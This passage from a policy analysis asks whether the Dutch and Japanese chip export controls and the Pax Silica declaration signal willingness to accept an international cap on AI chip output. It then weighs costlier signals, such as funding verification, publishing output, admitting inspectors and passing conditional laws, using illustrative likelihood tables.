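ASML's accounts show no obvious loss from the export controls. China provided about 14% of its revenue in 2022 and about 36% in 2024, as Chinese factories bought many of the machines they could still get. For 2025, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives 27%, while a Dutch member of parliament cited 33%, and an expected 20% for 2026, in a parliamentary question (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The two figures for 2025 probably differ because one includes servicing and the other doesn't. Measuring what the controls cost ASML would require estimating what it would have sold without them. That is difficult because factories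 that expect a ban buy early, which makes the controls look harmless at first and more damaging later.

In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official threatened unilateral action if allies did not tighten their export controls further, according to van Gerven's *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (2025). In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

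The Dutch government has resisted. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that each country is responsible for its own export rules and that such broad measures could significantly affect chip companies' revenue. In November his ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government objects to who decides as well as to the losses, so its statements don't show that it would refuse a cap it had negotiated itself.

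American pressure also makes Dutch and Japanese concessions harder to interpret. If Washington would block the sales anyway, the Netherlands loses little by blocking them first, so even a government unconcerned about the risks of AI would do it.

### Why export controls don't test willingness to accept a cap

Export controls restrict who may buy chipmaking machines, whereas an output cap limits how many chips all factories may produce. To use invented numbers, suppose ASML can build 100 machines a year and controls stop it from sending ten to China. If customers in Taiwan and South Korea take eight of the ten, ASML still sells 98. Under a treaty that cut planned chip output by 20%, those customers would have no use for the extra eight and might cancel some of their own orders.

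Export controls and output caps also have different motives. A government that wants its allies to win a race in AI has equally good reason to keep chipmaking machines out of China and to build more chips at home. When the Dutch minister announced the 2023 export rules, she said she had drafted them to avoid "unnecessary disruption to the global manufacture of chips" (Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023)), whereas an output cap would disrupt manufacturing on purpose.

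The export controls are decent evidence that both governments will put a profitable export at risk for security or an alliance. But governments that would reject a cap on chip output seem about as likely to have imposed the controls as governments that would accept one, so the controls are little evidence of readiness to accept a cap (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Export controls on chipmaking equipment gave the Japanese and Dutch governments some of the experience that a cap on chip output would require. Japanese officials had to define the equipment by the technology it uses or by a performance threshold, and a treaty would need a similar definition of an AI chip. Dutch officials now decide license applications one by one.

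### Pax Silica

The same governments have signed the Pax Silica declaration, which seems to point the other way. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. Seven countries signed in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2025). The Netherlands and the European Commission, on behalf of the EU, signed in June 2026. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, counted 25 signatories by August. Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*).

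Every government at a chokepoint of the chip supply chain has backed Pax Silica in some form, but only two of them, the Netherlands and Japan, were on the early lists for the Paris Call. The Dutch government gave jobs, financing and keeping its leading role in chips as its reasons for joining Pax Silica (Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026)).

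In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments "encourage", "support" and "seek" cooperation. The closest they come to output limits is a promise to coordinate against "the market distortions of overcapacity", which is a complaint about other countries' subsidized factories. The original text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, referred to "state-backed overcapacity" and "coercive" dependencies, while the version on the Lithuanian government's website refers to "overcapacity" and "excessive" dependencies. A country that trades heavily with China can sign the softer wording more easily, so the later signatures may mean a little less than the first seven.

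The companion *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries had signed by August, is harder to reconcile with a cap on chip output. Its signatories say they want a "pro-growth regulatory environment", wider access to computing power and faster development of semiconductor industries. A government that meant this literally would not want its factories to make fewer AI chips.

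But it is inconsistent to dismiss signatures on the AI safety declarations as cheap talk and treat signatures on Pax Silica as proof of opposition to a cap on chip output. Pax Silica is also non-binding, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that critics hold this against it. A government that favored a cap would still want a reliable supply of the chips it permitted. Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands on the same trip to Washington on which he lobbied against the MATCH Act, so his signature evidently did not mean that he agreed with his hosts about exports. Japan and South Korea later signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 and the Netherlands did not, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) observes that the ten signatories left open how they would carry it out.

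### Five actions that would be more informative

The table lists five steps that a government willing to accept a cap could take before any treaty existed. Only one comes fairly directly from the literature (CSET counts sustained verification as an installment cost), and the other four are inferences from signaling theory. The last two columns are illustrative and based on an observer who initially sees a 10% chance that the government would accept a cap.

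| Action | Kind of cost | How an unwilling government could imitate it cheaply | Share taking the step: willing, unwilling | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding verification work | Installment | With a small research budget that also helps export enforcement | 90%, 70% | 13% |
| Publishing chip output | Installment | With unaudited totals | 80%, 50% | 15% |
| Withholding subsidies for new plants | Sunk | By cutting subsidies that its chipmakers don't need | 30%, 15% | 18% |
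| Admitting inspectors to plants | Sunk and installment | By opening only old plants | 30%, 5% | 40% |
| Passing a law that caps output once others do | Tied hands | By setting a condition that others will never meet | 40%, 4% | 53% |

**Funding verification work** is probably the easiest of these actions to imitate, because a government can fund the same technology for other reasons. The US State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system in Panama that would check shipments cryptographically and use AI to assess their risk. Such a system might one day help inspectors trace chips, but the State Department wants it for secure trade. Announced funding is also not a sunk cost until it is spent. The public listing for the Panama project showed total funding of $0, and Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of a separate $250 million Pax Silica fund the government had committed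 or spent.

Publishing chip output is little evidence by itself that a government would accept limits, since members of the steel forum reported plant capacities without accepting any. It would be stronger evidence if the government had the figures audited and published them before negotiations started, because it could then no longer inflate the baseline from which a treaty measured cuts. A government also gives up more by publishing if one company dominates its chip industry, since the national total would come close to disclosing that company's production.

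**Withholding subsidies** for chip plants saves a government money, so what it sacrifices is jobs and market share, and that loss is large only if rivals are subsidizing their own plants. However, it has a lasting effect that the other steps lack. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action after which a state would find it difficult or impossible to do what others fear. They are discussing AI systems, but an unbuilt factory is a simpler case, because the country would need years to build one before it could greatly exceed a cap. Europe has gone in the opposite direction. The Commission adopted a package that included a second Chips Act shortly before it signed Pax Silica (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

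**Admitting inspectors.** Admitting foreign inspectors is partly a sunk cost, because a fabricator cannot recover trade secrets once an inspector has learned them. Patell and Guest note that anyone verifying limits on AI must check known systems and rule out hidden ones. Inspectors of chip plants would face the same two tasks, but a leading-edge plant is harder to hide than software because it is large, expensive and dependent on a few foreign suppliers. A country with no advanced plants risks nothing by offering to admit inspectors, so its offer should be treated as weak evidence that it is ready to accept limits.

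**Passing a conditional law.** A conditional law would require the government to limit chip production once named competitors had done the same. The MATCH Act has a similar structure, because the Commerce Department's obligations depend on whether other countries act within a fixed period. The law would be a stronger signal if it said ministers "must" restrict production rather than "may", because an unwilling government could pass the weaker version and never use it. Chipmakers will lobby hard against a mandatory law, so a government that gets one through parliament will have shown that its legislature is willing too. CSIS notes that Japan and the Netherlands would need intensive legislative work even to join a small group that controlled DUV equipment, so having a law already in place would remove an obstacle.

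None of the five is a reducible cost. The escrow deposit that Patell and Guest suggest would be one if governments adapted it to chips.

A government could also combine several steps. Patell and Guest think this may reassure rivals when no single measure would. If the first three steps in the table were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 4.1 and raise the estimate from 10% to 31%. But they aren't independent, because a government that wanted to stop chip smuggling would both fund verification and collect production data. Steps that have different innocent explanations combine better. A government short of money might cut subsidies, but a lack of money would give it no reason to let foreigners into the country's factories.

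### Misread signals and mixed motives

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, see other governments as more unified and deliberate than they are, and assume that their own intentions are clear to others. A costly signal could therefore fail even if the sender designed it perfectly. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Officials in Beijing who see Western technology policy as containment might read a Dutch limit on chip production as one more export control.

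Mistaking other laws for a cap can weaken the evidence much more than overlooking real caps. For example, 40% of willing governments and 4% of unwilling ones would pass the conditional law in the table. If an observer overlooks 30% of these laws, a willing government is still ten times as likely as an unwilling one to be seen passing one. But if the observer notices every such law and also mistakes other laws for a cap in 10% of the cases where a government has not passed one, it will see a "cap" from 46% of willing governments and about 14% of unwilling ones. The ratio falls from 10 to 3.4, and the estimated probability that a government seen passing a "cap" is willing falls from 53% to 27%.

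Governments can reduce both kinds of error by telling rivals in advance what a step is meant to signal. CSET recommends building costly signals into tabletop exercises and into dialogues with allies and competitors. Rivals are also less likely to read a step as containment if it visibly limits the sender's own factories. These measures won't persuade an observer who already assumes that every move is a trick.

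Even an observer who sees a signal accurately may not know the motive behind it. Japan's controls could reflect concern about military technology, a wish to stay on good terms with the United States, or both. According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*, the Japanese government said it was not aligning with the American measures, and it left re-exports outside its rules. That could mean Japan had its own reasons, or that it was doing the least that would satisfy the United States.

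The best evidence that a government is ready to accept a cap is an action that its other possible motives would not explain. Competition with China does not explain a limit on a country's own output, and neither does American pressure, at least while the US president rejects international governance of AI. A wish to raise chip prices could explain it, since a cap can work like a cartel's quota, but a government could rule out that motive by taxing away the extra profit. Observers rarely need to know the exact motive, only whether a government with no intention of accepting a cap would have taken the same step.

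### Silence and conditional pledges

A willing government may do none of these things. It may be withholding its agreement until it gets something in return, or waiting because its chipmakers would cut investment as soon as it signalled support, while their competitors would not. Inaction is then weak evidence of unwillingness. If 80% of willing governments and 95% of unwilling ones take none of these actions, inaction lowers the estimated probability that a government is willing only from 10% to about 9%.

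Taiwan's silence is especially uninformative because summit hosts rarely invite Taiwan. But it can take a public position without signing anything, as it did when it endorsed Pax Silica, and its legislature could pass a conditional law without an invitation.

A conditional pledge, such as "we will cap output if South Korea, the United States and China do", makes it safer for a willing government to commit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any pledge brings 1 in good publicity. A willing government gains 6 if all the producers cap their output and loses 4 if it caps alone. An unwilling government loses 10 under any cap it has to keep, and inspectors would catch any cheating. Whether each government pledges depends on how likely it thinks the others are to join.

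| Chance that others join | Who makes an unconditional pledge | Who makes a conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nobody | Both types |
| 20% | Nobody | Only willing governments |
| 40% | Only willing governments | Only willing governments |

If the chance that the others join is 20%, even a willing government expects to lose by promising unconditionally, because it would probably end up capping chip output alone. Observers couldn't tell its refusal from an unwilling government's. The conditional pledge binds a willing government only if the others join, which is what it wants. For an unwilling government, the same pledge carries a 20% chance of losing 10, which outweighs the publicity.

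If the condition has only a 5% chance of being met, the conditional pledge also fails as a signal, because an unwilling government can make it and expect never to have to keep it. Any condition that requires the participation of "all states", or of a country that everyone expects to refuse, has this weakness. Similarly, a government can support a treaty it doesn't want in a forum where it expects another state to veto it. A condition that named three or four producers, at least some of which had already passed similar laws, would be much harder to exploit.

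Early signatories of the autumn 2026 calls took more risk with Washington than late ones, but the reverse is therefore true of conditional pledges. The first government to make one risks little, while the last government needed to bring the pledges into force makes a promise that takes effect immediately.
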